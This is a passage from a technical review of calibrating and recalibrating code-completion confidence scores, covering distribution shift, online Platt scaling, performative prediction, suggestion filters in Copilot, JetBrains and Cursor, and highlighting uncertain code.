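| | Accepted | Share in January | Share in June |
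|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Calls to an unfamiliar library | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| All suggestions at 0.9 | | 34% accepted | 18% accepted |

Developers still accept each kind of suggestion at the same rate, but the map's forecast of 34% is now almost twice the true rate. Covariate shift leaves the map calibrated only if all cases with the same score have the same probability of acceptance, or if the mix of cases at each score stays constant. Grouping loss can therefore turn into miscalibration when the mix changes.

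Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, simulated an extreme case of pure covariate shift. The probability of the outcome depended on one number, x, and alternated between 10% and 90% every five units of x. That rule stayed fixed while the average of x rose from 0 to 24 over 6,000 cases. Their classifier, trained on the first 1,000 cases, was still accurate between cases 1,501 and 2,000. By the last 500 cases, it predicted high probabilities where the true ones were low, and low ones where they were high, so the best Platt map for those cases had a negative slope.

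They also simulated the other two shifts. For label shift, the base rate fell steadily from 95% to 5%, with normally distributed scores of equal variance in both classes. In that case, Platt's straight line stays exactly right if its intercept moves by a total of 5.9. For concept shift, the probabilities of 10% and 90% both drifted towards 50%. The right slope shrinks to zero, and no map can make the forecasts useful because the score no longer carries any information.

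### Correcting for a new base rate

Under label shift, one number repairs the whole map. If the base rate moves from r to r′, a forecast p becomes p′, where

ln(p′/(1−p′)) = ln(p/(1−p)) + ln(r′/(1−r′)) − ln(r/(1−r)).

If the acceptance rate falls from 35% to 26%, its log-odds fall from −0.62 to −1.05, so every forecast drops by 0.43 on the log-odds scale. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of 0, which become −0.43, or 39.5%. A forecast of 20% becomes 14%, and one of 80% becomes 72%. In a Platt map, this adjustment subtracts 0.43 from the intercept and leaves the slope unchanged.

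The correction is wrong if something other than label shift lowered the acceptance rate. Take a map with two confidence levels that developers accept 20% and 50% of the time, equally common at first. The acceptance rate can fall from 35% to 26% in several ways:

| Cause | Share at low confidence | Accepted at low confidence | Accepted at high confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 20% | 50% | 0.66 |
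| Label shift | 53% | 14% | 39.5% | 0.66 |
| Covariate shift: more low-confidence suggestions | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Concept shift: developers turn against high-confidence suggestions | 50% | 20% | 32% | 0.58 |

After the covariate shift, the old map is still right, and correcting it would lower the average forecast to 19%, seven points below the actual acceptance rate. After the concept shift, the corrected forecasts average 27%, close to the actual acceptance rate, but they are six points too low at low confidence and more than seven points too high at high confidence. Comparing the average forecast with the acceptance rate therefore reveals the first mistake but not the second.

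The last column provides a better check. Tasche proves that label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, so a different AUC on the new data rules out label shift. The share of suggestions at each confidence level is another clue, available before developers have accepted or dismissed any of them.

Label shift is most plausible when the outcome causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms. A developer decides after seeing the suggestion, so there is no particular reason to expect pure label shift in an editor. It is safer to estimate the new intercept from fresh outcomes while holding the slope fixed. This still assumes that all the log-odds moved by the same amount, but it requires only about 2,000 suggestions.

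### Recalibrating without new outcomes

Tasche works on credit risk, where a lender may know new borrowers' characteristics and have an estimate of their overall default rate long before anyone defaults. Acceptance labels arrive within seconds, but a team predicting retention, test results or security may similarly have a rough idea of the overall success rate and no labels for individual suggestions.

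Knowing the new base rate isn't enough, because many different maps give forecasts with the right average. Tasche compared eight of them on an artificial rating scale with 17 grades. The default rate rose from 1% to 5%, and the distribution of borrowers over the grades changed a lot. "Implied AUC" is the AUC that the ratings would have if the new probabilities were correct:

| Method | Average forecast (target 5%) | Implied AUC |
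|---|---|---|
| Original data, no recalibration | 1.0% | 0.802 |
| Multiply each probability by a constant, with a cap at 100% | 5.0% | 0.950 |
| Label-shift correction | 6.0% | 0.930 |
| Line in log-odds, chosen to keep the AUC | 5.0% | 0.803 |

The label-shift correction missed the target because label shift changes only the proportions of defaulters and non-defaulters, and no such change could have produced the new distribution of grades. Like the capped method, the correction also implies that the ratings suddenly became much better at separating good borrowers from bad ones.

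Tasche therefore recommends using the AUC as a second target, choosing the slope and intercept so that the average forecast equals the new base rate and the implied AUC equals the old one. This gives two equations for two unknowns. The approach is reasonable if the scores rank cases about as well as before, but it would have failed for the covariate and concept shifts in the earlier table, where the AUC fell. Five of the eight methods met both targets almost exactly, but those five did not all agree on the individual probabilities.

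All eight methods also make the new probability a function of the old one. Tasche points out that this is a strong assumption, because it means the old probability still contains all the information about the outcome that the case's features provide. The assumption fails for code-model confidence if developers' habits or the position in the file affect acceptance.

The general map in the JetBrains study was fitted on masked code and tested on logs, and it may have needed an intercept correction. Koohestani and colleagues don't report its average forecast, but the ECE of 0.092 limits how far that average could be from the acceptance rate of about 26%, so it was between 17% and 35%. If it was near either end of that range, moving the intercept would have removed most of the measured calibration error. If it was near 26%, the errors were in the shape of the curve, and moving the intercept would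 have achieved little. The outcome also changed, from similarity to the original code to acceptance, so a formula that assumes only the base rate changed would have been hard to justify.

### What changes in a code assistant

A completion tool changes constantly, and so do the people who use it. These are the shifts one would expect from common changes:

| Change | Likely effect on the map |
|---|---|
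| New version of the model | The same situation gets a different suggestion and a different confidence, so the old map may not apply at all |
| New users | Covariate shift, because different people stand behind each score |
| Growing experience | Concept shift, for example when a developer learns to distrust long suggestions |
| New programming language | Covariate shift, possibly with scores that were rare in the fitting data |
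| New interface | Concept shift, for example when suggestions appear after a longer pause |
| New filter | Covariate shift among the displayed suggestions |

A model update can break a map even if the suggestions stay the same. If the new version doubles the log-odds of every confidence, a suggestion that used to score 0.73 now scores 0.88. Developers accept it as often as before, but the old map now gives it a higher predicted chance of acceptance. Halving the map's slope fully corrects this, but changing only the intercept does not.

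Acceptance rates change when the product changes. Pavlichenko and colleagues report that using Mellum for cloud completion typically raised acceptance. De Moor and colleagues randomly assigned users to a version with or without a filter and measured a relative increase in acceptance of 33% for Python, 47% for Java and 48% for Kotlin. The groups were small, with 62 to 151 users each. A 33% relative increase would raise a base rate from 26% to about 35%, the reverse of the correction worked out above.

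Acceptance rates differ even more between tools. Users of Ansible Lightspeed initially accepted 65.9% of suggestions, according to *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*. Going from 26% to 65.9% is a change of 1.7 in log-odds, enough to turn a forecast of 50% into 85%. A map fitted in one tool would be useless in the other without refitting. Spiess and colleagues found much the same when they moved a map from line completion to function writing.

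There is much less evidence on how the same people's acceptance changes over time. Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance differed between working hours and weekends, but this is a weekly pattern rather than a long-term trend. In the 2026 comparison of accepted and rejected suggestions, acceptance was associated with older versions of the editor, which could reflect the interface, the model or the kind of person who postpones updates. Koohestani and colleagues pooled their six months of logs without giving monthly rates. A table of acceptance by month and confidence, restricted to developers who were active throughout, would show how quickly a map goes out of date.

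### Logs that a filter has shaped

An editor's logs contain outcomes only for the suggestions it displayed, so a map fitted to them describes only suggestions that passed the filter in use at the time. Suppose a model generates 1,000 suggestions with a confidence of 0.7. The filter hides 600, of which developers would have accepted 5%, and shows 400, of which they accept 35%. The logged acceptance rate at that confidence is 35%, but the rate for all 1,000 would have been 17%. If the company removes the filter and relies on the map instead, the map's forecast will be about twice the actual acceptance rate.

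If the editor uses the map to filter suggestions, it collects no outcomes for the ones it hides. Suppose it hides every suggestion with a forecast below 20%, and a better model then raises their true acceptance rate to 30%. Refitting the map on new logs won't correct the forecasts, because the logs contain no new data in that range. Refitting can correct forecasts that are too high, because developers see the overrated suggestions and dismiss them. Underestimates that keep suggestions hidden can therefore last much longer than overestimates, unless the editor sometimes shows suggestions it would normally hide, as JetBrains does when it switches off filters to collect training data.

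### Forecasts that change what they predict

If the editor displays its forecast, it may influence the developer's decision. Koohestani and colleagues cite research in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's confidence, sometimes after the interaction had ended. They tested their displays only as static mock-ups, so they couldn't measure how much a displayed forecast would change acceptance.

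*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the effect as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model. The usual response to a shift is to refit, but when predictions are performative, each new map changes the data again.

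A simple loop, adapted from a coin-flipping example by Perdomo and colleagues, shows what can happen. An editor shows two equally common kinds of suggestion. Without any forecast on display, developers accept 70% of one kind and 30% of the other. With a forecast on display, each percentage point above or below 50% moves acceptance a quarter of a point in the same direction. For the better kind:

| Version of the map | Displayed forecast | Acceptance that follows |
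|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| Limit | 76.7% | 76.7% |

The first map was perfectly calibrated on the old logs but became miscalibrated as soon as developers could see it. Each refit shrinks the remaining gap to a quarter of its previous size, and the process converges to 76.7%. The map at this limit is called performatively stable because refitting it on data collected while it is in use returns the same map.

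The forecasts at the stable point have a Brier score of 0.179, which is not the best achievable. If the editor displayed exaggerated forecasts of 90% and 10%, developers would accept 80% and 20% of the corresponding suggestions. Those forecasts are ten points off, but their Brier score is 0.170, which is lower and therefore better, because they push developers towards decisions that are easier to predict. The code does not improve in either case. Tuning the forecasts for the best score on the editor's own logs could therefore reward influencing developers instead of informing them.

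Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise, refitting may never converge. In one of their examples, the event happens whenever the forecast is below 50% and never happens otherwise, so a forecaster who refits after each round switches between 0% and 100% forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a forecaster converges to stability however the data respond, provided they use an online algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. No single forecast is stable in the switching example, so such an algorithm can reach only a random mixture of forecasts there.

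### Can a forecaster guarantee calibration?

Online recalibration updates the map as outcomes arrive, instead of fitting it once. Statisticians asked much earlier whether a forecaster who learns this way must eventually become calibrated.

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian forecaster expects to be well calibrated. Such a forecaster starts with a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes and updates by Bayes' theorem. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected difference between each outcome and its forecast is zero, whatever happened before. The forecaster is therefore certain that these differences will average out to zero in the long run, even within a subset such as all the days with a forecast of 30%. Dawid considered this result destructive for Bayesian theory, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and a coherent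 one can't allow for that possibility.

The result also depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) found that coherent forecasters can always expect to be calibrated if they know every earlier outcome when they make each forecast. Without that feedback, the expectation holds only under further conditions. An editor that hides some of its suggestions lacks full feedback because it can't observe whether developers would have accepted them.

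Oakes (1985) showed that no prior makes a forecaster calibrated for every sequence that could actually occur. The reason is the same construction that kept the refitting loop from settling, in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is 50% or less. Every forecast is then at least 50 percentage points away from the outcome, and always in the same direction for the same forecast, so the calibration error is at least 0.5. This doesn't contradict Dawid, whose forecaster gives such a sequence a probability of zero, but a forecaster who is certain of being calibrated can still be miscalibrated if the world behaves differently than expected.

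In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way out, which is to choose the forecast partly at random. An opponent may know the probabilities of the possible forecasts but not which one the forecaster will draw. Gupta and Ramdas describe a simple version of the method that Foster published a year later:

1. Allow only the forecasts 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, each the midpoint of an interval ten points wide.
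2. If the outcomes that followed one of these forecasts have a frequency inside its own interval, use that forecast again.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where events were too frequent after the lower one and too rare after the higher one.
4. Choose between the two at random, and favour the one whose frequency is closer to its interval.

Suppose the event happened 46% of the times the method forecast 35%, six points above that forecast's interval, and 38% of the times it forecast 45%, two points below that forecast's interval. The method picks 45% with probability 0.75 and 35% with probability 0.25. If the event happens, the lower forecast's record gets worse and the higher one's gets better. If it doesn't happen, the reverse is true. The two effects balance on average (0.25 × 6 = 0.75 × 2), so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. In the long run,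 the expected calibration error falls to about half the width of an interval for any sequence of outcomes.

The method uses no information about the particular case it is forecasting. Gupta and Ramdas ran it on hourly rain records from Pittsburgh for 2008 to 2012. After about 2,000 forecasts, it gave a 35% chance of rain every time. It had rained in about 37% of the cases, so the forecasts were well calibrated but had practically no skill. If a sequence alternates between rain and no rain, a constant forecast of 50% is as well calibrated as a perfect one. A guarantee of calibration for any sequence has to hold even for sequences nobody can predict, and for those the base rate is the best available forecast.

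A developer who sees a forecast on the screen reacts to the number drawn, which Foster and Vohra's opponent can't do. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that stay calibrated against a chosen collection of tests even when they influence the outcomes. But the paper also shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the extreme case where developers accepted suggestions with exactly the displayed probability, every forecast would be calibrated. Always displaying 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25 and always displaying 100% would give a perfect score of zero, but neither number would help anyone judge the code.

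### Online Platt scaling

Gupta and Ramdas combine online learning with a score that carries information about each case. Their online Platt scaling starts with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, which leaves the confidence unchanged, and updates both after every outcome. With s for the log-odds of the confidence, p for the forecast and y for the outcome, one update is

g = (p − y) × (s, 1)

A ← A + g gᵀ

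(a, b) ← (a, b) − 10 × A⁻¹g.

The vector g is the gradient of the log loss. The matrix A starts at 100 times the identity matrix and accumulates past gradients, so the steps get smaller over time. Suppose the first suggestion has a confidence of 0.9 and the developer dismisses it. The log-odds are 2.20, so g = (1.98, 0.90), and the update lowers the slope to 0.81 and the intercept to −0.09. The forecast for the next suggestion with a confidence of 0.9 is then 84.5%.

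The guarantee limits regret, the total log loss of the online forecasts minus that of the best fixed Platt map, chosen after all the outcomes are known. If confidences lie between 0.01 and 0.99 and that best map satisfies √(a² + b²) ≤ 3, regret after T suggestions is at most about 100·ln T + 1, whatever order the outcomes come in. For a million suggestions, the bound is a negligible 0.0014 per suggestion. For 33 suggestions, the average per device in the JetBrains logs, it is more than 10 per suggestion, whereas always predicting 26% has a log loss of only 0.57 per suggestion. Actual regret is usually far smaller than this worst case, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for a map that learns from one typical developer.

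It also doesn't guarantee skill, because the best fixed Platt map may be a flat line at the base rate. If the acceptance rate at each confidence level keeps changing, even the best fixed map may be poor.

Gupta and Ramdas tested online Platt scaling on four public datasets about bank marketing, credit defaults, customer churn and fetal health. They sorted the cases by a characteristic such as age to create drift, and trained a random forest on the first 1,000 cases (626 for fetal health). The uncalibrated forest and a Platt map fitted once had clearly the highest calibration errors. Online Platt scaling had lower errors, and a map refitted at regular intervals on all the data so far did nearly as well. The differences were smaller when they shuffled the cases to remove the drift.

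An extra step called tracking gave the lowest calibration error in every experiment. It sorts the online forecasts into ten bins and replaces each one with the average of earlier outcomes in its bin. If the event followed 85% of past forecasts between 70% and 80%, the next forecast in that range becomes 85%. This can correct a curve of the wrong shape, which updating the slope and intercept can't do. Replacing the average with Foster's random choice inside each bin guarantees a limit on the expected calibration error for any sequence, but the limit shrinks slowly. With ten bins, it is 0.25 after 10,000 cases and 0.07 after a million.

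Gupta and Ramdas call the loss of sharpness from these corrections insignificant because it was only about 0.005. Sharpness is resolution plus the square of the base rate, so resolution fell by the same amount. That hardly matters on datasets with a strong signal, but at a base rate of 26% it lowers the possible skill by 0.026, more than the average skill of the personal maps in the JetBrains study.

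Other work now treats online Platt scaling as a standard baseline. *MARGIN* (2026) recalibrates the stated confidence of several language models working together. It compares its method with online Platt scaling and with a second baseline that ignores stated confidence and uses the model's success rate over its last 200 answers as the forecast. The second baseline can follow a changing base rate, but it can't distinguish a model's good answers from its bad ones.

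### Following one developer or all of them

The personal maps of Koohestani and colleagues are a form of online recalibration. Their advantage over the general map combines the effects of fitting to one developer, learning from real acceptances instead of masked code, and adapting to changes over time. A comparison with one shared map that kept learning from all developers' responses to suggestions would have separated the first effect from the other two.

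Such a shared map would have plenty of data. The logs contain about 137,000 suggestions a day, enough to measure each day's acceptance rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. A single developer's changes are much harder to follow. Suppose a developer's acceptance rate falls steadily from 35% to 26% over 1,000 suggestions, and the editor estimates it from the most recent ones:

| Suggestions used | Error from chance | Error from old data | Typical total error |
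|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 points | 0.5 points | 4.4 points |
| 360 | 2.3 points | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 4.5 points | 4.7 points |

The best window here is about 360 suggestions, more than ten times what the average device produced in six months. An editor can therefore correct quickly for a new model or interface that affects everyone, but most changes in one person's habits will end before it has enough data to detect them.

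## Using recalibrated confidence to filter and flag suggestions

An editor can use a forecast of acceptance to decide whether to show a suggestion at all. Suppose an accepted suggestion gives the developer a benefit B, a dismissed one costs C in lost attention, and a hidden one does neither. If the developer would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion is worth

p·B − (1 − p)·C

on average, which is positive when

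p > C / (B + C).

If the benefit of an accepted suggestion is three times the harm of a rejected one, the threshold for showing a suggestion is a 25% chance of acceptance. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use the same numbers in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* to explain how the code editor Cursor learns when to make a suggestion.

### Setting the threshold

*When to Show a Suggestion?*, the 2024 study of GitHub Copilot, measures benefit and cost in the programmer's time. Its threshold is

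(reading time + waiting time) / (time to write the code after a dismissal − time to edit it after an acceptance).

Suppose a suggestion takes 3 seconds to read, the code takes 20 seconds to write by hand, and an accepted suggestion needs 8 seconds of editing. With no wait, the threshold is 3/12 = 25%. If the programmer also waits a second for the suggestion to appear, the threshold rises to 4/12 = 33%.

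The best threshold therefore varies from one suggestion to the next. A single word that takes one second to read and saves two seconds of typing needs a 50% chance of acceptance to break even. A function that takes 10 seconds to read and saves a minute needs only 17%. But these times are hard to predict. The Copilot study's best model of reading time explained just 13% of the variation, so the study instead compared the acceptance probability with a constant.

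If recalibration has collapsed every forecast to 26%, a 25% threshold shows everything and a 27% threshold shows nothing. Here is what three invented forecasts achieve on 100 suggestions, of which the developer would accept 26, with B = 3 and C = 1:

| Forecast | Skill | Suggestions shown | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% every time | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| 21% for half, 31% for half | 0.01 | 50 | 12 |
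| 10% for half, 42% for half | 0.13 | 50 | 34 |

All three are perfectly calibrated. A skill of 0.01 is enough to triple the net benefit because the two forecasts lie on either side of the threshold. If the threshold were 15%, the same forecasts would change nothing, since the editor would show every suggestion anyway. So a confidence filter could still be worthwhile despite the low skill in the JetBrains logs, but its value would depend heavily on the threshold.

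### A fixed probability or a fixed share

An increasing recalibration map preserves the ranking, so a rule that shows the top 30% of suggestions selects the same ones before and after recalibration. A rule that shows suggestions above a fixed probability can select different ones. In the example of ten suggestions, every raw confidence is at least 0.5, so a 25% threshold shows all ten. The developer accepts three and dismisses seven, for a net benefit of 3 × 3 − 7 = 2. The Platt map fitted to log-odds turns the three raw confidence values into 8%, 19% and 52%, so the editor shows only the four suggestions in the top group. The developer accepts two of those, and the net benefit is 3 × 2 − 2 = 4.

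The editor could get the same result without Platt scaling by hiding everything with a raw confidence below 0.76, where this map's forecast is 25%. But someone would have to find that number by trial and error, and find a new one whenever the estimated drawbacks or benefits changed. With calibrated forecasts, the editor can calculate the threshold from those estimates.

### Filters that use more than confidence

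Most deployed filters combine many signals. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of Copilot, which found that it scored suggestions using a logistic regression with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues can only guess that the score was a calibrated probability of acceptance, but if it was, the cut-off implies that the benefit of showing a suggestion the user accepts is nearly six times the harm of showing one the user rejects.

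The trigger and the filter in JetBrains' editors are classifiers built from decision trees. The trigger uses 120 features available before the model runs, and the filter has a few hundred more. De Moor and colleagues tested both on randomly assigned users. "Completed code" is the share of all the characters a developer writes that come from completion, and every figure except the number of users is a relative change:

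| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Cancellation rate | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Completed code | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |
| Users in both groups | 278 | 205 | 157 | 3,511 |

\* Not statistically significant

The filters clearly raised acceptance, although part of the gain came from fixed rules that hid suggestions such as code that would not compile. Completed code fell by a similar amount in all three languages, but the fall was not significant in any of them. With only a few hundred users, the test could easily have missed a real loss of 10%.

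A filter can raise the acceptance rate while reducing the amount of completed code. Suppose developers see 100 suggestions and accept 26. If a filter hides 40 suggestions, including 4 they would have accepted, they accept 22 of the remaining 60. The acceptance rate rises from 26% to 37%, a relative increase of 41%. But developers accept 15% fewer suggestions, and if these are of average length, the amount of completed code also falls by 15%. The filter is still worth having if each accepted suggestion adds B = 3 to the net benefit and each rejected one subtracts C = 1, because the net benefit then rises from 4 to 28.

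The JetBrains figures fit this pattern. If accepted suggestions kept the same average length and developers wrote the same amount of code, the filters must have hidden 35% to 42% of the suggestions. At a base acceptance rate of 26%, developers would have accepted about 7% to 10% of the hidden ones, well below a 25% threshold. These estimates are as noisy as the test itself, but they suggest that the filters mostly hid suggestions developers would not have accepted.

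The trigger experiment also shows why old logs can't fully predict the effect of a filter. The trigger blocked about 20% of requests, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that users changed how they worked with completion, which created more opportunities for suggestions.

### Copilot and Cursor

The Copilot study used two weeks of logs from 535 Microsoft programmers working in Python. Its classifier combined the model's confidence with the length and content of the suggestion, the surrounding code, and the programmer's last five actions. On programmers excluded from the training data, it reached an AUC of 0.78, which would correspond to a skill of about 0.2 for well-calibrated forecasts under the equal-variance assumption used earlier. A version given only the context and the session, without the suggestion, reached 0.63.

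The study then calculated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden some of these suggestions:

| Suggestions hidden | Share of these that programmers had rejected | Acceptance rate for the rest | Acceptances lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.5% | – |
| 25.3% | 94.7% | 28.3% | 6% |
| 52.9% | 91.3% | 38.0% | 20% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. The study reports a final acceptance rate of 45.6% and describes it as a probable overestimate. Its formula wrongly removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, but the filter would have removed accepted suggestions equal to 4.6% of all suggestions shown. The corrected rates hold only if programmers would have behaved the same way with fewer suggestions. GitHub later added a minimal version of the filter to Copilot.

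Cursor instead trains the suggestion model to withhold suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing, so the expected reward from a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The model doesn't have to output an estimate of that chance. Training requires user reactions to the current version of the model, and Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

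Selecting for acceptance can favour short suggestions, since the first line of a function is more likely to be right than the whole function. The Copilot study tested this on 164 Python problems with known solutions. A model of acceptance scored every beginning of each solution, from the first token to the complete code. When the prompt already included some lines of the solution, the highest-scoring beginning covered at most a fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. Cursor's actual reward accounts for suggestion size, which may reduce this bias.

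Rejections are also ambiguous, because a developer may reject a bad suggestion or an unwanted interruption. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) distinguish the two in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*. They trained their trigger model to predict a request whenever a developer had manually asked for a suggestion, even if the developer then rejected it. A developer who asks for a suggestion wants help, and even a rejected one may remind them of the function they were looking for.

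### Flagging parts of a suggestion

An editor could also show the whole suggestion and mark the parts most likely to be wrong. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to correct each of three flawed Python solutions written by Codex. One solution had no highlights, one had tokens with a probability below 0.694 highlighted, and one had tokens that people were likely to edit highlighted.

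To choose which tokens to highlight, the researchers first asked nine other people to correct the same solutions, six for each task, and highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 205 characters for token probabilities and 203 for predicted edits.

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
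| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers finished significantly faster when tokens were highlighted for predicted edits than for low probability, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit over no highlights. These tokens were often variable names or words such as `return` and `if`, where the model had several good ways to continue. In a program that converted numbers to base 7, the predicted-edit highlights marked only the superfluous "0" that caused the error, while the low-probability highlights marked correct code.

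Platt scaling would not have improved the highlights based on token probabilities. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose the cut-off to highlight a given amount of text, so an increasing map would have selected the same tokens. The predicted edits came from people who had already solved the same problems, an advantage that no real code editor could match. The experiment therefore shows that good highlights can help, but not that software can produce them for new code.

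Gros and Devanbu, who also worked on the JetBrains study, tried to produce such highlights automatically. For *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), they had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write programs for up to 1,775 problems. When a program failed its tests, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass. A line counted as correct if this patch left it untouched. They left out failed programs for which they had no patch, and compared four ways of estimating the chance that a line was correct:

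- Token probability takes the lowest probability of any token in the line.
- Resampling generates five more solutions and counts how often the line's tokens reappear in them.
- Stated confidence asks the model for a number for each line.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model as it processes the code. For GPT-4o, whose activations are not public, the probe used a Qwen model instead.

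The table gives the skill for whole lines after Platt scaling. RepoCod, one of the four problem collections, comes from popular GitHub projects and is the closest to everyday programming. For the RepoCod columns, the probes learned only from the other three collections:

| Method | GPT-4o, all problems | Qwen, all problems | GPT-4o, RepoCod | Qwen, RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
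| Resampling | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Probe, 7 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Token probability again showed bucket collapse, with an ECE of 0.01 and almost no skill. The probes did best overall but lost most of their skill on an unfamiliar kind of problem. Some of their overall skill may have come from detecting which collection a program came from, since the models made far more mistakes in some collections than in others. Resampling held up best on RepoCod. It needs five extra generations per suggestion. These can run in parallel, but they would use a lot of compute in a tool that makes a suggestion at every pause in typing.

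### When the developer knows something the model doesn't

A developer who sees a confidence score still has to combine it with what they know about the project. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a perfectly calibrated score can make it impossible to combine the two well. For code, the outcome in their argument has to be something like whether the suggestion is correct, not whether it is accepted, because the developer's decision determines acceptance.

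They assume that a rational person trusts a suggestion more when the score is higher, and also when their own confidence is higher. The following example puts numbers into a construction from their proof. The six combinations that occur are equally common, and each cell gives the share of suggestions that are correct:

| Developer's own confidence | Score 30% | Score 40% | Score 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
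| Low | 10% | – | – |
| Medium | 10% | 70% | – |
| High | 70% | 10% | 70% |

The score is calibrated. A third of the suggestions with a score of 30% come from the cell where 70% are correct and the rest from cells where 10% are, so 30% are correct overall, and the other two columns also match their scores. The developer's judgement is also informative, because the share of correct suggestions rises from 10% to 40% to 50% with their own confidence. But a highly confident developer should accept at a score of 30%, dismiss at 40% and accept again at 70%, which nobody who trusts higher scores more would do. If accepting a correct suggestion gains 3 points and accepting a wrong one loses 1, the best possible decisions gain 90 points per 100 suggestions, and the best decisions that follow a consistent rule gain 80.

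The problem disappears if the share of correct suggestions never falls when the score and the developer's own confidence both rise or stay the same. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this condition human alignment. Small violations cause only small losses. Calibrating the score separately at each level of the developer's own confidence is one way to meet the condition, and amounts to multicalibration with those levels as the groups. In the example, the editor would then display either 10% or 70%, whichever was right for that developer and suggestion.

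An editor would need to measure the developer's confidence before displaying the score. Asking the developer about every suggestion would take longer than reading most of them. The editor could try to infer confidence from behaviour, but the Copilot study suggests this would miss a lot. For the 21 programmers who had labelled their own sessions, a model predicted acceptance with 62% accuracy from the logs alone and 84% with the labels. The editor would also need data on which suggestions were correct, which acceptance logs don't record.

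Evidence that alignment improves decisions comes from outside programming. The 2023 paper analysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks, including dating paintings and recognising cities. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the cities task, where the scores were almost perfectly aligned. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the paper advises caution in interpreting this result.

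*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment on 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards the players saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, the share who ended with the best guess was at least 15 percentage points higher in the two well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group.

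That comparison mixes two effects, since the groups also saw different cards. A cleaner test kept the poorly aligned cards and recalibrated the AI's probability for each level of the players' own confidence. The share of best guesses rose by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for any gain was weak for players who had started with the wrong guess. Recalibration reduced the maximum misalignment only from 0.20 to 0.12, so better alignment might help more. The game is an easier case than an editor, though, because the players stated their confidence every time.

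### What developers want to see

Koohestani and colleagues also studied how an editor should present a reliability signal. They held 90-minute sketching sessions with three professional designers and 30-minute interviews with five developers, then surveyed 153 developers who used AI coding tools at least once a month. The designers recommended showing little by default, with details on request. The interviewed developers wanted reasons more than scores and preferred signals that covered several lines. All five wanted to set the thresholds themselves.

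The survey compared two static mock-ups. One added a yellow marker to an ordinary completion, with a note that appeared when the mouse hovered over it. The other highlighted lines of medium reliability in yellow inside a panel of generated code. On five-point scales, both received median ratings of 3 for usefulness, 3 for effect on trust and 2 for disruption.

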